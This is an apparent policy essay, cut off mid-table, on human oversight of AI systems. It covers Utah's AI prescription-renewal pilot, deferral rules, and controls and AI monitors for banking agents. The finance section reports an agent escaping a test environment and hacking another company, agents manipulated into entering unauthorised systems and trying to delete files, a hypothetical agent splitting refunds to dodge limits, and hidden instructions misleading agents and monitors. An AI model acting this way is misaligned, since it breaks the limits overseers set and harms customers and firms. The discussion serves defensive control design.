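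Clinics have been slow to adopt these systems, even though the FDA has cleared at least two competitors and Medicare pays for the test. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for it up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The test also checks for less than a specialist would, who might notice glaucoma. A patient with a clear result may not realise that the software looked for only one disease.

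Responsibility is fairly clear, however. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, has argued that the maker of an autonomous diagnostic system should be liable for its errors, and the company carries malpractice insurance.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has given software a broader task with less evidence to support it. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

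In the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state hopes to reduce doctors' workload and help patients get their medicines without a gap. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. A prescription renewal costs the patient $4.

The main limits come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

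| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190 listed drugs, with no controlled substances |
| Permitted action | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, without starting or changing a treatment |
| Repeat renewals | A limited number before the patient must see a clinician |
| First 250 patients | A doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Doctors review every decision afterwards |
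| Later patients | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Ending the pilot | The state or the company can withdraw at any time, for any reason |

The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had, and then decides whether to renew the prescription. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. If the software can't read the label, the patient gets only an email address for technical support.

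The review periods are the weakest part of the design. Doctronic moves from one period to the next after a set number of patients, not after reaching a set accuracy. Its proposal lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The list has about 190 medicines, so 250 patients average fewer than two per medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the 250- and 1,000-patient counts as applying to each group of medicines, which would make the test much stronger. Under the agreement, however, they apply to patients across the whole system.

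Doctronic cited as evidence its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's AI prescription pilot, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wants the pilot halted. The board's chair, Alan Smith, says patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months.

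A related objection is that the software may lack the information it needs to recognise a difficult case. Some of the listed medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. A paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can see the results. According to the paper, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The software can ask a patient whether she had the test, but she may misremember. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, poses a similar problem. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure and the software can't.

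Utah considered requiring access to patients' health records. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state weighed the benefits against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription, which is a fair comparison. Doctronic says clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, its software may ask more questions than a busy doctor does, though the doctor can still open the patient's file without speaking to her.

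If a renewal harms someone, it may be hard to establish who must pay. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance and promises to cover claims against the two state agencies involved. However, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, the company's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists. The state also exempted the software from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, who might need it to prove what went wrong.

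Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests the company received from January to September, according to company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic relays. It is unclear how many of the others went to a doctor, fell outside the limits or came from patients who gave up. The company reports 97% agreement between the AI and doctors and no adverse events, though a patient who came to harm might not have told it. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the renewals for the state. In 13 cases flagged for safety, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI.

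If all 13 were among the completed renewals, more than 2% of completed renewals would be affected. To know whether that rate is bad, the state would need the same clinicians to review renewals by ordinary doctors as well, without knowing which renewals were the doctors'.

Utah has expanded the experiment anyway. In October it added pilots for prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy plans and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors must still review every acne case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

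### When software should pass a case to a person

Most autonomous systems need a rule for deferral. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic version in 1970.

Let an error cost 1 and a review cost *d*, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the system acts alone when its chance of error is *e*, the expected cost is *e*. If it defers, the cost is *d*. It should therefore act alone only when:

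*e* ≤ *d*

If an error costs £50 and a review costs £5, then *d* is 0.1 and the system must be at least 90% confident before it acts alone.

The right value of *d* varies from case to case. Suppose a doctor's review of a renewal costs $20. If wrongly renewing a vitamin causes $50 of harm, *d* is 0.4 and the system needs only 60% confidence to act alone. If wrongly renewing a blood thinner causes $20,000 of harm on average, *d* is 0.001 and the system needs 99.9% confidence. Both kinds of medicine are on Utah's list, so a single confidence threshold would be a mistake. Banks can defer doubtful card payments much more freely, because a text message costs almost nothing and the customer knows whether she made the payment.

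The rule works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. In an example of 10,000 cases with *d* at 0.1, the system reports 95% confidence in 8,000 and acts alone, and it defers the other 2,000. The table compares a calibrated system with one that is right only 80% of the time in those 8,000 cases.

| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
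|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors when acting alone | 400 | 1,600 |
| Cost of reviewing the other 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 1,800 |
| Cost of reviewing all 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The calibrated system costs 40% less than reviewing every case, while the overconfident one costs 80% more. Both send reviewers the same number of cases, so the reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

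To detect the problem, somebody has to examine cases the system did not defer. In a random sample of 400 from the 8,000, a calibrated system should have made about 20 errors and the overconfident one about 80. An organisation has to repeat this check, because a system that was well calibrated for last year's patients may be badly calibrated for this year's, for example if many of them have a new disease. A generative model is harder to check, because any confidence level it outputs is also generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

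Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *r*, deferring costs *d* + *r*, and the system should act alone when:

*e* ≤ *d* + *r*

With *d* at 0.1 and a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, the system needs only 85% confidence to act alone. For cases so hard that reviewers get 30% wrong, the system should act alone with as little as 60% confidence, because a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is sufficiently more accurate than the machine. Researchers have built systems that learn from past cases when a particular reviewer tends to be right, and defer accordingly.

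The second formula calls for caution for two reasons. An organisation that wants to cut staff could justify the cuts by overestimating *r*. *r* may also rise over time, because a reviewer who sees only the hardest 5% of cases gets no practice on ordinary ones. According to DIGIT, the Financial Stability Board's final report lists loss of staff skills among the risks of AI.

### Limits for AI agents in finance

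A screening tool makes one decision per patient, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and could go wrong at any of them. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours, but its chief analytics officer said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

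American bank regulators have left AI agents out of their guidance on models, so a US bank has to look elsewhere for advice on limiting what agents do. The Financial Stability Board suggested several controls in its June draft. A firm can forbid some actions and require a person's approval for others, such as high-risk steps or anything outside the agent's original task. For payments, especially with customers' money, it can require one or two people to approve amounts above a set value. It can also log everything the agent does and keep the agent out of the payment system, so that an employee has to carry out the transaction.

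Here is how a bank might apply these controls to an agent that handles complaints about wrong charges. The amounts are invented.

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read the complaining customer's transactions | Allowed, with a log entry |
| Read other customers' records | Blocked |
| Refund up to £100 | Allowed, with a log entry |
| Refund £100–£5,000 | One employee approves |
| Refund more than £5,000 | Two employees approve |
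| Change a customer's address or bank details | Blocked |

An agent trying to settle a £900 complaint quickly might pay nine refunds of £100, each within its limit, so the bank would also need a limit on the total per customer and per day. It should build these limits into the payment software, not just into the agent's instructions. DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An instruction not to delete files may fail in such a case, but an agent whose account has no permission to delete them would also have to get around the access controls.

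The nine refunds also help explain why the Financial Stability Board dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". A new employee with a £100 limit would understand that she wasn't supposed to split a payment to get round it, and she would worry about losing her job. Many controls on employees depend on both, and a bank can't assume that an agent has either. Some personnel controls do apply to agents, such as giving each one its own identity and only the access it needs.

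The other main change in October was a request for approval triggers based on risk. The draft had already mentioned checkpoints for high-risk actions, but the final text also calls for closer oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reports. Policymakers had become more worried after several incidents. In one, in July, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

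A value limit is the simplest trigger, but it misses actions that involve little money and do a lot of harm, such as closing the account that receives someone's wages. A bank could add triggers for actions that are hard to undo, for payments to new recipients and for customers it knows to be vulnerable.

### Reviewing 40,000 actions a day

Triggers are attractive mainly because they save so much labour. Suppose a bank's agents take 40,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 1,333 hours a day, which is the work of 167 people on eight-hour shifts. If the triggers select 2% of the actions, people have to review only 800, which takes under 27 hours and needs four reviewers.

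The reduction in reviewers is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because nobody reviews for eight hours without a break and the selected cases should be harder than average. At ten minutes each, 800 cases would need about 17 people. This is still a tenth of the original number, and they would have time to open the file.

But reviewers can now catch only the harmful actions that the triggers flag. Suppose 100 of the 40,000 daily actions are harmful. Good triggers might flag 90 of them, and poor ones only 30. With the poor triggers, 70 harmful actions a day would go through even if the reviewers never made a mistake.

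The bank can guard against this by reviewing a random sample of actions that set off no trigger. Reviewing 400 a day at two minutes each would take one or two more people. With 70 harmful actions among each day's 39,200 unselected ones, the sample would contain three or four in a five-day week. The bank would learn fairly soon that its triggers were poor, but about 350 harmful actions would have gone through by then. If the triggers missed only ten a day, the sample would contain about one every two weeks. Sampling therefore suits common mistakes that the bank can correct afterwards. The bank should either give any action that could ruin a customer its own trigger or forbid it.

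### Using AI to monitor AI

According to The Asian Banker, the Financial Stability Board expects some firms to need AI to help monitor their agents, because people cannot follow so many steps in real time. Some securities regulators are trying a similar approach, called "AI as a judge", in which one system assesses another. Doctronic's proposal also has a language model check every conversation with a patient.

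The benefits could be large. Suppose that 400 of the 40,000 daily actions are wrong, and that a monitor detects 90% of those but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It would miss only 40 wrong actions a day and produce about 1,150 warnings, which five people could review at two minutes per warning.

That calculation assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of errors when the agent fails. If the bank builds both from the same model, they may misread the same invoice in the same way. The monitor might then catch only half the errors and let 200 through. An attacker who hides instructions in a document to mislead the agent may also mislead a monitor that reads it. A monitor from another supplier helps if it makes different mistakes from the agent. A bank is better off enforcing the firmest limits, such as the ban on changing bank details, with a few lines of ordinary code, because instructions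 in a document cannot override it.

Industry replies to the June draft put more emphasis on records. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board that firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of a person or ordinary software, and that other preventive controls depend on this. A monitor can't judge whether an agent has exceeded its authority if the log shows only that "the payments team" made a transfer. Stephen T, who replied as an individual, raised the harder case of outside agents, such as a customer's own AI agent asking the bank to make a payment. The bank then needs to know whom the agent represents and what that person authorised it to do.

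Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned more broadly that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose whatever they were already doing from a voluntary menu. A bank could choose AI monitoring because it is cheaper than employing reviewers, without finding out how well it works. A supervisor could test the monitoring by asking the bank to insert known errors into its agents' work each month and report how many the monitor caught.

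## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

An organisation can test human reviewers the same way it would test an AI monitor, by planting errors and counting how many they catch. That count is incomplete because reviewers also change some decisions that the software got right, as supporters of autonomous systems point out.

Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 but introduces errors into 38 of the 950 correct ones. Although she caught most of the software's mistakes, the number of wrong outputs has risen from 50 to 58.

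In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, *c* is 60% and *s* is 4%, so the left side is 0.030 and the right side is 0.038. The table shows how small *s* has to be as the software improves, for a reviewer who always catches 60% of errors.

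| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors she fixes | Share of correct outputs she can spoil before review adds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who overturns one correct decision in 50 would improve the results of the first two systems and worsen those of the third.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If each missed illness that a reviewer catches prevents £1,000 of harm and each false alarm she adds costs £200, then her 30 fixes are worth £30,000 and her 38 false alarms cost £7,600. A hospital could reasonably want this reviewer even though she adds more errors than she fixes.

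### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when an accurate AI system starts to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. Participants learned beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its advice by hand. The advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

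The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. People were therefore making more mistakes because of the bad advice, not because the sounds were getting harder.

The participants also did worse than the software while it was working well, scoring 81% in the first block to its 90%. They must therefore have answered wrongly on at least 9% of the sounds that it had classified correctly. In the other three blocks they beat the software but did worse than people working unaided.

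Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported it. Those who judged first grew less confident in their own unaided answers before their trust in the system fell, even though those answers were as good as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

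The experiment was a hard test in some ways. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, and only about one in nine worked in cardiology. The results held when the researchers controlled for experience, but a sample this small could easily fail to reveal a difference. Participants knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording came from, whereas a doctor at a bedside would also have the patient's symptoms and vital signs. Participants also got no feedback on the right answers, which makes a failing system harder to spot. Real faults may develop more slowly, or come and go. Because the last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, it is unclear how much each contributed to the low score.

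Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person unaided. In the first block, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, and in the later blocks they did worse than unaided people. Which criterion matters depends on the alternative. An insurer that would otherwise let software settle small claims by itself needs reviewers who beat the software, while a hospital that would otherwise have no software needs its doctors to do at least as well with it as they did before.

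Gaube and colleagues add a less demanding goal, that a person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. Nurses might take over well when a screen goes blank but still miss a wrong answer that looks plausible.

### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Reviewers might improve if they saw what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

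| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

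In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the patients with the favourable label and thought it worked. The AI probably didn't cause all of that second mistake, since people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. Every physician in the experiment saw the labels, so it can't show how much the AI contributed, but the difference between the two groups of patients shows that the AI had some influence.

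Physicians' own treatment choices could make the labels look accurate. A physician in the first experiment who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of 30 "barely sensitive" ones will see about 20 recoveries in the first group and 14 or 15 in the second. The whole difference comes from how many patients she chose to treat in each group. To discover this, she would have to compare only the patients she treated, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

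Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors generally learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients, but it is less convincing for how they rated the drug after 60 patients.

Doctors have made similar mistakes with material they knew well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

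| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those 12 mammograms wrong.

### When doctors ignore good advice

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and in severe cases the patient may need a new valve. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) had each of five cardiologists at one American hospital read the same 200 heart ultrasound scans twice, once with AI advice and once without, with a four-week break in between.

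Half of the scans showed severe stenosis. The software flagged all 100 of these, plus 18 of the 50 moderate cases. The cardiologists recognised 79% of the severe cases without the software and 84% with it. The trial's main measure, how often a reader ranked a severe case above a non-severe one, rose from 86.5% without the software to 88.3% with it. Both improvements could be due to chance.

Two of the five readers became significantly more accurate with the software. Four did better on the hardest severe cases, in which the valve is very narrow but the pressure difference across it looks moderate. All five read faster, averaging four and a half minutes per scan instead of six.

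The researchers then ran an unplanned (post-hoc) analysis that excluded the cardiologist whose accuracy had worsened. The other four improved significantly as a group. But excluding that cardiologist was bound to make the software look more helpful, and the software's manufacturer sponsored the trial. The planned analysis, which found no clear gain in accuracy, is more reliable.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest why reviewers may not benefit from good AI advice. In their experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, though information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence. If a radiologist and the software both flag the same shadow, she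 may count it as two reasons for concern.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

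People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing. The first result could reassure a bank that had to keep a person in the decision for legal reasons, but a bank that was free to choose would, on average, have done better using only the person or only the software, whichever was better.

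When people were better than the AI to begin with, the two together usually beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study with the same setup. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it can't.

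AI has improved a lot since those experiments and probably now outperforms the person checking it in many more tasks, but the losses have not necessarily grown. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a later healthcare meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the combination outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

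### Loan officers, fraud analysts and claims staff

There is much less evidence from finance, although some of it is more encouraging. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a microloan company in Asia, and Arizona State University's *Better together* (2025) reports the default rates. When the company's staff judged applications using a large set of data, including shopping habits and phone use, 10.6% of borrowers defaulted. The default rate was 5.2% when AI decided alone and 3.1% when staff decided with the help of the AI and its explanations.

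Staff improved on the AI's decisions when they had both the larger data set and the explanations, but not when they had only one of them. Lu and Zhang think the combination made staff reconsider cases and notice facts the software had overlooked.

A default rate counts only approved loans, so a lender can lower it by refusing more people. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a related field experiment in which staff and an algorithm together also made better loan decisions than either did alone. Lu offers some reassurance about refusals in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), saying that staff reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. The gains came from a few well-chosen corrections, and staff who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the results worse. Disagreements were most useful when the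 algorithm's output seemed contradictory, for example when it recommended a refusal but listed mostly favourable facts.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice at a large European savings bank, found that bankers with the final say over an AI's advice did not make the inefficient overrides that some people had feared.

Experiments on fraud are rarer. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a test in which fraud analysts reviewed real payments that a model was unsure about, with and without explanations. In a follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), one analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than the job because there were far fewer transactions to review. Such tests may therefore overstate how well reviewers perform on the job.

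Many other "loan officers" in this research are volunteers playing the role. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), they lost 5 or 10 cents for a wrong decision. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to a percentage on a screen, but it is weak evidence of how an underwriter behaves with 60 files to clear and a sales manager waiting.

There seem to be no comparable experiments with insurance claims staff. On Glassdoor, a site where workers rate their employers, 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Many adjusters said they had to fix the software's mistakes, so they evidently catch some, but nobody has counted how many they miss.

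### Explanations and confidence scores

The most popular remedy is to show users an explanation of the software's output, but on average this has not worked. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and marked-up images explaining its output did not significantly reduce this loss.

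Explanations may help more when they point the reviewer to something she can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for Los Angeles court staff who review lawsuits over unpaid debts, with files that average 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the tool recommends an answer and highlights the passages or tables in the file that support it. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6% more accurate and about 26% faster with the tool than without it. The study didn't test a version of the tool without citations, so the citations may not explain the improvement. But the fraud analysts also asked for explanations they could easily verify against other data. A claims reviewer would probably also find "see the discharge note, page 3" more useful than a list of the model's most important variables.

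In an online experiment, the FCA (2025) tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions. Listing the data that the algorithm had used made it harder for people to notice incorrect data but helped them challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*.

Reviewers may also avoid explanations that could reveal an AI's bias. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it marked down women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations.

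Showing reviewers the software's confidence has worked no better. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from this either. In the face-matching experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, telling people how accurate the AI was brought no benefit. When people were shown how similar the AI judged two faces to be, they relied on it more in general but were no better at rejecting its wrong answers. The 96% accuracy figure in the heart-sound experiment may have had a similar effect.

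Software can instead withhold its recommendations in uncertain cases. *From model failure to system harm* mentions that selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias. Like other forms of deferral, this fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

### Judging first, or judging separately

Many researchers had hoped that reviewers would think harder if they had to record their own view before seeing the software's. In the heart-sound experiment, this did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The judge-first group's unaided answers had been better than their final ones, so they must have changed many correct answers after seeing the advice. Judging first also takes longer, though it may help doctors keep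 their skills.

This is one experiment with an unusually bad system, and the method may still work for other tasks or with training. But if the problem starts when people see the advice, an organisation could withhold it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent judgments is more accurate than giving people AI advice. In its "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and the software judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

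Suppose people are wrong in 20% of cases and the software in 10%, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong in 2% of cases, and they disagree in 26%. If a second person decides the disputed cases and gets a fifth of them wrong, that adds 5.2%, for a final error rate of 7.2%. This is lower than the rate for either the people or the software alone. The organisation pays for an average of 1.26 human judgments per case instead of one. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a blurred scan or a missing payslip tends to mislead both the people and the software.

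### Planted errors and training

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A bank could similarly add files with known errors to the ones its underwriters check. An underwriter who checks 200 files a day with a 1% error rate will see only two errors, and she may stop looking. If the bank adds eight files with known errors, she will have ten to find.

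The rarity of errors may matter, since people's answers in the face-matching experiment became biased when mismatched faces were less common. But planted errors seem to be untested as a remedy among people who review AI decisions on credit or treatment. They could make the underwriter so suspicious that she overturns more correct decisions, so the bank would have to measure that as well. It would also need a reliable way to remove the planted files before anyone acts on them.

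Slightly more evidence supports training. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the Vaccaro meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30). When they received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31).

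This could be why explanations have been so disappointing, since a reviewer who never learns the right answer can't tell which explanations to believe. However, the estimated effect of explanations with feedback is uncertain enough that it could be zero. The studies also differed in other ways, and none randomly assigned who received feedback.

The physicians in the Vinas experiments received feedback after every patient, but it did not help them. They saw only the outcome of their own choice, not what would have happened otherwise, and nobody told them whether the label was right. Much of the feedback in real jobs is like this or worse, since lenders learn about defaults late and seldom learn about wrongful refusals. Training on old cases with known outcomes avoids the delay. A bank could show new underwriters 200 past loans with the software's scores, have them decide each one, and then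 tell them whether the borrower repaid, though it would still lack outcomes for the people it had refused.

### Lighter workloads and better incentives

Reviewers with little time miss many errors even when no AI is involved. Before building their tool, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the company claiming the money. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on such a case and must check more than a dozen requirements. In 4% of the cases, the company should not have won, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. The research assistants who found these errors spent about 14 minutes on each case. They also had detailed guidelines, and three of them checked every file, so extra time was only part of their advantage.

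*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender who make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers contributed less to profits at peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner, though the effect was small. Complicated applications reduced their contribution more. The study compares cases as they arose, so it can't show how much a lighter workload would help. An experiment could give half of a bank's reviewers 30 files a day and the other half 60, and compare how many of the software's errors each group catches. None of the studies described here did this.

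Extra time is useful only if reviewers have a reason to use it. A reviewer paid by the number of files she closes earns the most by agreeing with the software. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested paying people for making independent decisions, which reduced overreliance and improved results. Fixed rewards led some participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy, but varying rewards did not.

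### A trial that would settle the question

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call for research on what reviewers do in their real jobs, including how often they overrule the software. Researchers would also need to find out how often reviewers were right to overrule it. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, has registered a randomised trial that comes close to this. It will compare credit decisions made by loan officers at a commercial bank with an AI assistant, by other officers without it, and by the assistant alone.

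An ideal trial would use an organisation's own staff, real software and normal workload, and would last at least several months. The organisation would randomly assign each case either to a person working alone or to one who sees the software's output. It would also record what the software would have decided by itself in every case, so that it could learn how well the software would have done without letting it treat patients unsupervised.

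If the software chooses between two options, comparing it with the reviewed decisions requires judging only the cases the reviewer changed, because the other results are the same with or without her. At the rates in the opening example, she corrects 30 of the software's decisions and spoils 38 in every 1,000 cases. A trial would need about 8,300 reviewed cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. She would have changed about 570 of them, which a panel of experts could judge without knowing which answer came from the software. To estimate how many errors she missed, the panel would also have to examine a random sample of the cases she left alone.

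No panel can judge whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, a bank would have to approve a random sample of the applicants the software and the underwriter disagreed about, then wait to see who defaults.

The trial should also simulate a system failure, since reviewers may handle a system's ordinary errors well and still fail to notice that it has stopped working. For a week, the organisation could add old cases with increasingly bad advice to the reviewers' workload and record how many cases each reviewer goes through before reporting a fault. None of these decisions would affect a real person.

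## Do overrides make decisions better?

An underwriter overrides the model if she approves an applicant with a predicted 12% risk of default when her bank's limit is 10%. Her override helps if she has relevant information that the model didn't use, such as the reason for the applicant's missed payments, but does harm if she is guessing or doing someone a favour. Overrides are harder to judge in lending than in an experiment where the right answer is known, because a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

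### How lenders keep overrides under control

Credit scores usually go up as risk goes down. Lenders therefore call it a low-side override when staff approve an applicant who scores below the threshold, and a high-side override when they refuse one who scores above it. Suppose 6,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants pass the threshold. If staff refuse 300 of them, the high-side override rate is 5%. If they approve 400 of the 4,000 who fail, the low-side rate is 10%.

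These definitions come from the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the guidance that examiners of American national banks used for almost 29 years. It sorted overrides by reason.

| Type | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
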